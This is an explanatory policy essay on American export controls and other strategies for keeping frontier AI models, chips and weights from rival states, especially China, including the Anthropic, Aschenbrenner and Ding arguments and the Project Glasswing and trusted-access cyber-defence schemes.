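# Withholding Frontier AI from Adversaries: The Strategy and the Scenarios Behind It

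## What is withheld, from whom, and by what means

Withholding frontier AI from adversaries is a policy in which a country that leads in artificial intelligence keeps its most capable systems, and the means of building them, from rival states. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so what is withheld changes from year to year. The United States is the main country doing this, and China is the main target. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what export controls mean for countries without a frontier developer, roughly nine-tenths of the world's computing power for building and running such models is in American or Chinese hands.

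The policy has two versions. Broad denial means denying a rival all frontier AI, from chips to finished models, to hold a general lead. Selective withholding means denying it only certain dangerous capabilities, usually for a limited time, and selling or sharing the rest. Both are based on scenarios in which a rival uses frontier AI for cyberattack, espionage, persuasion or autonomous warfare, and both rely on the same body of law.

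### Six layers

A frontier model sits at the end of a long supply chain, and a government can try to cut that chain in six places.

The chain starts with the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light, and an older generation uses deep ultraviolet. A country that cannot buy these tools has to invent its own or settle for worse chips. Dutch and Japanese companies make many of them, so the United States negotiated matching controls with both governments. China still buys a good deal of American chipmaking equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) puts these sales at $1.4 billion in 2014, $6.8 billion in 2021 and $4.2 billion in 2024. Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026) reported that the chairmen of two House committees were still complaining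 of gaps in the controls on these tools in 2026.

The United States also restricts the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A rule about chips needs a performance threshold, so chipmakers can design products that fall just under it. When the United States restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, the company cut the speed at which its chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. The United States restricted the modified chips in October 2023, and Nvidia released another, the H20.

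A company can also use chips it has never owned. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast episode from January 2025, the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that AI chips, unlike missiles, can be used remotely from anywhere. The analyst Dylan Patel added that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of American cloud companies, and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. For some years, then, a Chinese firm that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in nearby countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.

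Training a model produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power to run them can use the model without paying to train it. A thief who copies the file therefore bypasses much of the protection that chip controls provide. So does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. A later order cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

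Most customers use a model over the internet through a programming interface, or API, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. API access is the only layer at which the supplier can watch what customers do and cut off their service. Customers can still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers.

The last layer is what researchers know, and the precedent for withholding it is discouraging. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Academic papers and open-source software spread the methods anyway, and the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the further lesson that AI experts take their knowledge with them when they move to whichever country offers the best rewards and machines.

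A rival can get around control at one layer by using another, because it does not need all six. To build a frontier model, it needs skilled people and a lot of computing power, which it can get by making chips, importing them or renting them. To use somebody else's model, it needs only an API account, or a copy of the weights and a smaller stock of chips. A government that closes two of these routes makes the capability harder to get, possibly much harder, but denies it only if the remaining routes are also closed or are much worse. Nearly all of the routes involve chips, which are physical objects that cross borders, and this partly explains why American policy began there.

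### The law

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications, and unlike earlier export statutes it has no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, gives each entry a classification number, and states which destinations require a licence.

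A licence is permission for a particular transaction. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review an application alongside Commerce, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the dispute goes through a series of committees that should finish within 90 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). Applications reviewed under a "presumption of denial" are usually refused, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. BIS can therefore loosen or tighten a control considerably by changing the review policy, without changing the list.

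US export controls can apply to disclosures made inside the country. If a laboratory in California would need a licence to send a controlled design to China, it also needs one to show that design to an employee who is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa, because the law treats the disclosure as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to the *Deemed exports* guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In 2019 BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export licence applications, about 4 per cent of all licence applications. Roughly 44 per cent of the deemed-export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

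Other controls depend on the buyer or the intended use. An end-use control requires a licence when the exporter knows that the goods will be used for a forbidden purpose, such as a weapons programme, even if the goods appear on no list. The Entity List requires a licence for exports to named organisations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Its weakness is that it covers only the organisations it names. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sold its phone business Honor to a government-backed consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers. A later rule extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year, to 9 November 2026.

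Making a rule takes time, and companies that see one coming can stockpile. BIS can avoid this with an "is informed" letter, in which it tells a single company that the company now needs a licence to send specified items to certain places or people. In May 2025 BIS used such letters to require licences for the makers of chip-design software to sell to China. These requirements are also easy to trade away. BIS lifted this one in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets.

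No statute defines "adversary" for AI. The working list is Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The chip rules add Macau. The list reflects arms policy, not an assessment of any country's AI industry. The rules apply by ownership as well as location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is treated as Chinese. Even before November 2026, exporting advanced chips required a licence for about 40 countries and for companies anywhere with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

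Export law developed to control things that move, such as crates, files and blueprints, and this limit shaped later controls. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS advised for years that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

The main steps run as follows. The entries up to August 2025 follow the Congressional Research Service's 2025 briefing unless they name another source.

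- October 2022: BIS required licences for advanced chips, and for the tools to make them, when bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) refers to this as the October 7 rule.
- October 2023: BIS caught the chips that Nvidia had designed to fall under the first thresholds, and extended some controls to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate.
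- December 2024: BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in order to feed data to their processors, and added 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations to the Entity List.
- January 2025: the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule.
- April 2025: the Trump administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law.
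- August 2025: BIS approved sales to China of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).
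- January 2026: BIS moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- June 2026: the Commerce Department required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its most advanced models, and relaxed the order within weeks.
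- November 2026: BIS restricted the renting of computing power to companies from D:5 countries through data centres abroad, and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

Between August 2025 and January 2026 it became easier to sell good chips to China. But later in 2026 the controls expanded to cover models in operation and rented computing power, which they had barely touched before.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

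The Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these measures and tried to cover several layers at once. It grew out of problems with export licensing. From 2023 the United Arab Emirates, among other countries, needed licences for advanced chips, because American officials suspected that Chinese organisations were reaching such chips through foreign clouds and shell companies. The Emirati company G42 got its chips only after months of talks, in which it agreed to divest from Chinese firms, remove Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner. Officials liked the outcome but could not repeat the process for every country. They wanted a standard system, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), which sets out the tiers as follows.

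| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Essentially unrestricted |
| Two | Most of the world, including India and many NATO members | Roughly 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or double that with a US agreement |
| Three | Adversaries, including China, Russia and North Korea | Effectively none, as before |

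Companies could get around the national caps by qualifying as trusted operators. A firm based in a tier-two country could apply for a higher limit of its own if it made security and human-rights commitments. Large cloud companies such as Microsoft could get blanket permission to build in most countries, provided they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside tier one, and no more than 7 per cent in any single tier-two country, such as India.

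The rule also placed model weights under export control for the first time. The new classification, 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. No model then met the threshold. Heim estimated that the computing for such a model would cost more than $100 million and require perhaps $1 billion of hardware. Open-weight models were exempt, and the threshold was to rise automatically as they improved, presumably because there is little point in restricting a closed model when an equally good one is free to download.

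Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* points out that the control on weights also restricted the renting out of chips. Renting out chips was not an export, but handing over controlled weights would be, so the rule presumed that certain cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to an unlicensed export of weights.

Oracle called the rule the worst government technology idea in history, and Nvidia lobbied hard against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the former Trump adviser Matt Pottinger praised its approach, and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead. The rule took legal effect at once but did not require companies to comply until 15 May 2025. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports that on 13 May the new administration announced it would not enforce the rule, arguing that the rule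 would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

The rule remained law, though unenforced, until the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. Many accounts, including those of the Congressional Research Service and of Woodward and Rogoyski, date the rescission to May 2025. The powers behind the rule never lapsed, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models rested on the same 2018 Act.

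### Four questions

A government may be able to restrict something without needing to. Whether a given scenario makes withholding necessary depends on the answers to four questions, which organise the later sections.

1. Is the harm grave? Export controls cost sales and goodwill, so the harm has to be both serious and reasonably likely.
2. Does it depend on frontier models? If last year's model will do, or one that anybody can download, then the rival already has what it needs.
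3. Would defence be cheaper? If patching a hospital's servers stops the attack, that may cost far less than tracking chips through every data centre in Southeast Asia.
4. Can the capability be kept back long enough to matter? A delay of six months is worth a good deal if defenders use it to fix their software, and very little if nobody does anything with it.

Export law already contains a rough version of two of these tests. Since 1969, Congress has told the government to consider "foreign availability", meaning whether a rival can get a comparable item from a non-American source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. For AI, the test also has to cover how soon a foreign equivalent could appear, since a model that has none today may have one within months.

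Withholding is strictly necessary only when the harm is grave and requires frontier AI, defence cannot counter it more cheaply, and withholding can delay it for long enough. If a scenario fails one of these tests, withholding may still be worthwhile as one measure among several. Supporters of broad denial could object that this method assesses scenarios one at a time, while part of the appeal of a general lead is that it protects against harms nobody has thought of. The objection has some force, but it also makes the case for broad denial harder to check, because nobody can test an undescribed harm against evidence.

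## The case for keeping the whole frontier from rival states

The argument for broad denial is that frontier AI will soon determine which states are powerful, that China is only months behind, and that better controls could widen the gap to years. The fullest recent version is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude AI models. Anthropic published it on 14 May 2026, while President Trump was visiting China, as ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) noted.

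The reasoning has four premises:

1. Frontier AI will alter the balance of power between states.
2. The first state to hold a new capability can field it quickly, so even a short lead has military value.
3. China has the talent, energy and data to build frontier models, but lacks the compute.
4. An advantage in compute grows over time, because compute also produces better algorithms and, increasingly, better AI researchers in the form of models.

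If all four are true, the United States and its allies can widen their lead by closing the gaps in their controls. Anthropic puts the present lead at several months or more, and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible by 2028.

### What supports the premises

Chinese military planners already act as if AI will alter the balance of power. They hope to catch up with the American armed forces and then overtake them through what they call "intelligentization". According to Anthropic, the Chinese military is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with hacking. Better models should also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a country that leads in AI would probably pull ahead in other military technologies.

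Anthropic claims that a government can field a new capability in targeting, hacking or drone coordination in "weeks, not years". Its most concrete example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which can find flaws in software and chain them together without human help. With access to it, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it and could have pushed further into critical American infrastructure, presumably before anybody had patched the holes.

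Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that he saw a meaningful Chinese lag only in compute. He granted that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and that its industrial base is more than twice as large. He called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that could be controlled. Washington can restrict chips, but it can't do much about China's engineers or power stations. One analysis that Anthropic cites expects Huawei to produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

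Chinese models are nonetheless close behind. Anthropic credits Chinese talent for part of this and attributes the rest to workarounds. It says Chinese developers smuggle restricted chips or rent them abroad, and train their models on the outputs of American ones.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress by pushing engineers to do more with fewer chips. Anthropic replies that efficiency doesn't replace compute. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use a lot of chips, and a better algorithm is more useful to whoever has more chips to run it on. As models take over more of the research, the advantage of having more chips should compound.

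### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic illustrates the choice with two hypothetical futures.

| | Democratic lead | Near parity |
|---|---|---|
| Models | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| Causes | The US government closes gaps in the controls on chips and chipmaking tools, pays for enforcement and disrupts distillation | Distillation, rented chips abroad, weak controls on tools and looser chip sales all continue |
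| Cybersecurity | Democracies use better models to harden their systems | Chinese military hackers get into more infrastructure in most countries |
| World market | Chinese firms sell to a narrow group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread by being cheap and good enough |
| Rules for AI | Democracies set them, and can bargain with Beijing from strength | Beijing has significant influence over the markets it supplies |

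In the favourable scenario, American labs release an advance on the scale of Mythos in 2028, and it doesn't reach China until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable one, China's models are still slightly worse than America's, but China gains anyway because its government and companies put them to use faster.

To get the first outcome, Anthropic asks Washington to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres and tighten the controls on chipmaking tools. It wants Congress to make clear that distillation without permission is illegal, and the government to help American labs share information about it. It also asks the administration to promote American AI abroad, so that Chinese suppliers find fewer customers.

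The two futures leave out many possibilities. China might make more of its own chips than Anthropic expects, or the United States might build a long lead in models and then use them badly. Anthropic partly admits the second possibility when it says that fast adoption could outweigh worse models. In that case, denial isn't enough by itself, and a rival a year behind could still come out ahead.

### From stolen secrets to scarce chips

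Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had put most of this argument together by June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, compared the military advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thought a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. If AI systems improved themselves fast enough, a lead of a few months might be sufficient.

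But Aschenbrenner did not expect a chip shortage to stop China. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, which seemed good enough, and China could build power stations much faster than the United States. He feared that Chinese spies would steal the algorithms, or the weights themselves, from poorly guarded American labs, so he first demanded that the labs be locked down.

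Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, focused on chips instead. He and Matt Pottinger called for strong export controls in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). Within weeks DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to American ones, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had not. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000. He reasoned that smugglers can hide a trade worth $1 billion but would struggle to hide one worth $100 billion.

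In Amodei's account, what happened next depended on whether China got millions of chips. If it did, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI can help to build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, though Amodei was less confident of this than Aschenbrenner had been.

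In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen also warned against reading too much into DeepSeek's costs. The widely quoted figure of about $5 million left out the hundreds of experiments that came before the final training run.

Anthropic asked for more over the following year. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), his testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, co-founder Jack Clark asked for stronger chip controls and for export restrictions on certain model weights. He reported that both versions of R1 were about six months behind the American frontier on some security-related tests when released. By December 2025 Chhabra was also asking Congress to consider barring Chinese companies from using American frontier models over the internet. The May 2026 paper added the legal measures against distillation.

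The day after Anthropic's paper came out, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, published its own strategy. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, wants to deny adversaries advanced AI by securing the supply chain against theft and strengthening controls on chips, cloud computing and chipmaking tools. Mahmood argues that the government should prepare because AI might start to speed up weapons research in one year or in ten, and nobody knows which. Mahmood also goes further than Anthropic by proposing a "toolkit" to track dangerous foreign projects and potentially disable them.

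### Who would hold the lead

Advocates of broad denial agree about China, but disagree about who should have the frontier.

Mahmood's goal is American dominance, and the strategy gives allies no particular role. This avoids having to agree on rules with other governments, but it is hard to reconcile with the supply chain, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan provide tools, memory and finished chips that the United States can't easily replace.

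Anthropic and most think tanks prefer a coalition of democracies. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a small version that would include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It would leave out India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which are less closely tied to Washington. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a looser arrangement in which the United States and its closest allies would keep frontier training for themselves and deny China any compute that gives it a meaningful military advantage, but sell computing power below the frontier to countries such as India and Brazil. CNAS fears that a purely restrictive policy would push these countries towards other suppliers.

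The most centralised plan is a single national project. In *IV. The Project*, another of the 2024 essays, Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American labs would merge more or less voluntarily under government direction, with trillions of dollars from Congress and the backing of a coalition of democracies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a project, argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. It also notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI.

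Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* distinguishes between a project run by the US government alone, one that several democracies sponsor and oversee together, and development by regulated private companies. Allies would share in the decisions of a joint project instead of having to trust Washington with a national one.

Private companies still build frontier AI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an essay that checks Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, found that many of the technical ones had held up well by May 2026, but the political ones had not. The labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't approved trillions of dollars in spending, and Washington had loosened export controls. Some of his deadlines haven't passed yet.

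### Three motives

People support broad denial for different reasons, and the policy serves some of these better than others.

Military advantage is the most common reason for keeping the whole frontier from rival states. Amodei writes that the aim is to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits. But chip controls can't block only military uses, because the same chips can be used to design a drug or plan an attack. A government that wanted to share the benefits would have to sell or give away the results, such as the drugs.

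Another motive is to prevent automated repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and punish others, and the people given these jobs sometimes refuse. Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei lists four tools that particularly concern him: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI strategic advisers. The fear seems reasonable, but withholding frontier AI would only partly address it. Anthropic's main example, the surveillance of Xinjiang, used facial recognition and biometric data and didn't need frontier models. A lead of 12 to 24 months would delay more advanced repression by about that long, unless whoever held the lead used the time to change something. Amodei also warns, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that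 an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders in a democracy.

The last motive is to gain time for caution at home. In a ChinaTalk interview in February 2025, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on making its systems safe. If two countries were level, neither would dare to slow down. He pointed out that a country can get ahead either by accelerating or by holding its rival back, and only the second gives it more time to be careful. Aschenbrenner had made much the same point, and thought that a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety.

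This is the most interesting of the three motives, but it works only if the leader gives up some of its lead to be careful. In September 2026, while American models were ahead, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress (2026). A government that reasons this way might never consider its lead large enough to slow down. It is also unclear how much of a lead caution requires. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules under serious discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. If so, the United States already has enough of a lead to adopt them. A long lead is needed mainly for more drastic measures, such as stopping for months during rapid progress.

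The motives also conflict, because every month the leader spends on safety shortens its military lead by a month. Amodei acknowledges this trade-off, but official strategies that promise "dominance" seldom allow for it.

### What the advocates stand to gain

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy. It competes with Chinese developers whose models are often cheaper and sometimes free to download. Tighter controls would weaken those competitors, and the export promotion it asks for would help sell its own products. Anthropic also sells to the American security services. Clark told Congress that all 18 US intelligence agencies had its Claude Gov models, and The Decoder mentions a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The Decoder also mentions critics who accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition.

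Some of Anthropic's conduct suggests the opposite. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and Chhabra testified that no other frontier developer had done so. That presumably cost it some revenue. But Chhabra also asked Congress to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would remove Anthropic's competitive disadvantage.

In the summer of 2024, Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was already raising money for an investment fund based on the thesis of *Situational Awareness*. The fund later managed over $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University. Opponents of the controls have interests too, especially Nvidia, which loses sales because of them. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from sources without a stake in the outcome, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

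### Where the argument can fail

The view that democracies ought to lead in AI is a value judgement, but the four premises are empirical, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The premise about speed is the most open to challenge. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes it in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly through economies and armies. Electricity changed warfare over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding adds that Anthropic's source for "weeks" discusses development cycles in the Ukraine war, where there is a lot of evidence that people have exaggerated AI's role in drones.

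Ding is probably right about armies, but less so about hacking. A drone swarm needs factories, trained units and commanders who trust it, while a hacking model needs a data centre and some skilled operators, both of which China has. So the premise fits the Mythos example fairly well but the Gulf War comparison badly. When armies take years to field a new system, a 12-month lead in models could disappear before any army benefits from it.

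The Mythos counterfactual also has problems. It assumes the Party would quickly get hold of a private lab's model. Ding concedes this has some validity, since Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a lab to tell the government first, but it is unclear whether those rules cover AI labs. More importantly, the example shows the value of developing such a model first, and an American lab did so under controls that Anthropic considers full of loopholes. Defenders then needed enough time to patch their software. If three months is enough, the example supports a short head start but gives no reason to deny China the whole frontier for two years.

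The compute premise depends on timing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but called this almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. Ding agrees that timing is crucial but draws the opposite conclusion, because if AI takes a decade or more to change national power, the controls may mainly hasten an independent Chinese chip industry. Ding also mocks Anthropic for moving its date from 2026–2027 to 2028. This is unfair, because Anthropic wrote only that it expects such systems to have arrived by 2028.

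Theft could defeat the argument even if the compute premise is true. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one commenter objected that China could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately. Another replied that China would still lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale. That reply is reasonable for uses that need millions of copies, such as automating a whole economy's research, but weaker for a hacking campaign, which might need far fewer. Mahmood thinks that no major AI company could keep its models from a sophisticated foreign intelligence service. Yet Anthropic's paper doesn't include protection against such theft among its three requests, although Amodei asks for strong security standards elsewhere.

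Another difficulty is how much the US lead would have to grow. Mahmood says open-weight models catch up with the frontier in three months on average. If Chinese developers are that close, Anthropic's favourable scenario requires the gap to grow at least fourfold in about two years. Anthropic expects this because it thinks compute advantages compound. If they don't, the controls can hold a lead only while they keep working, and Washington would have to keep finding and closing new loopholes indefinitely.

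If compute advantages compound strongly, the policy becomes more dangerous, because a rival that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act before that happens. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that states would have a big incentive to disable each other's superintelligence data centres while they still could.

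## The case for withholding only the most dangerous capabilities

Selective withholding needs a much shorter lead than broad denial, and a few months may be enough. A developer that builds a model with a dangerous skill keeps it from the public, gives it first to people who can use it for defence, and releases it once they have had time to prepare. A rival will get something similar eventually, but by then defenders should have repaired many of the flaws the rival could have exploited. This strategy doesn't depend on whether advantages in compute compound.

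People can support both policies at once, as Anthropic and Matthew Ferren do. Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist, argues in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* for tighter chip controls on China and wider access for American defenders. Developers have now tried selective withholding, so there are some figures on how it works in practice.

### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its flaw-finding model, but did not release it to the public. The company's *Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They used the model through an API for defensive work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source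 security groups.

The partners searched their own code for flaws, and Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic reported in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a lot of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in a single version of Firefox.

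Open-source repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduced each flaw, checked its severity and looked for an existing fix before writing to the maintainers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Anthropic noted that many patches were still to come, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that its count had probably missed some patches. Still, several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

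On 2 June, the company admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each first had to meet the company's security requirements. White House officials had opposed an earlier plan to add about 70, partly because they feared misuse, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Officials Consider Three-Day Patch Rule in Wake of Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

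According to Ferren, White House officials saw a "cyber window of opportunity" and planned for American companies and agencies to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools. Within days of the announcement, the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve met the heads of the largest banks.

The government was slower with its own networks. In April the White House budget office told departments it was preparing safeguards before possibly giving them a modified Mythos, according to iTnews' *White House to give US agencies Anthropic Mythos access*. By June the intelligence agencies already had the model. But officials were still discussing whether the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, should use it to scan those networks, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are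 weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026).

### Vetting users, and letting the government go first

OpenAI puts less effort into restricting the model and more into checking who uses it. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified defenders a model that refuses fewer security requests. The company announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (mid-April 2026) that it was opening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

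By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders can also use it to analyse malicious software or check that a patch works. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will carry out test attacks on systems they have permission to attack. Users of the most permissive models must use phishing-resistant logins, and the safeguards still block work such as stealing passwords or breaking into third parties' systems. OpenAI says the Cyber version is mainly more permissive, not much more capable, so the public already has a model with most of the same skill, limited only by its refusals.

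Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

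By its own terms, the order creates no mandatory licensing, but the law firm HSF Kramer doubts that the scheme is voluntary in practice. Anthropic had shown the government its next models before release, but the Commerce Department still used export law against them on 12 June. The firm also cites press reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

To support repairs, the order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse, which the White House (2026) launched in July as Gold Eagle. It collects reports of software flaws, ranks them and coordinates the patches. This may cut duplicate work, but Gold Eagle can't install the patches on a hospital's computers. In *Gold Eagle*, the security company Luta Security objects that the government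 and most private organisations still lack the basic processes for handling flaws.

### How much time a delay gives defenders

The reasoning behind all these schemes comes down to a subtraction:

useful time = rival's delay − (time to find flaws + time to fix them + time to install the fixes)

If the result is positive, defenders finish securing their systems before the rival has the capability. If it is negative, some systems are still vulnerable when the rival gets it.

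Suppose the rival is six months, or 180 days, behind. A competent software company might need 30 days to find its serious flaws, since most Glasswing partners found hundreds in their first month. Anthropic reports that patching a serious flaw takes two weeks on average. Installing the patches might reasonably take another 45 days, since the industry waits roughly that long after a patch before publishing the details. The company and its customers would then finish about three months before the rival catches up.

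A hospital could fare much worse. The figures in its column are hypothetical, but the situation is familiar. An equipment maker takes two months to produce a fix, and the hospital takes another five to install it because it can't easily switch the machines off.

| Days | Software company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's delay | 180 | 180 |
| Finding flaws | 30 | 30 |
| Fixing them | 14 | 60 |
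| Installing the fixes | 45 | 150 |
| Useful time | 91 | −60 |

The hospital is exposed for two months instead of the eight it would have faced without the delay. A negative result therefore means that withholding helps but won't protect the hospital on its own.

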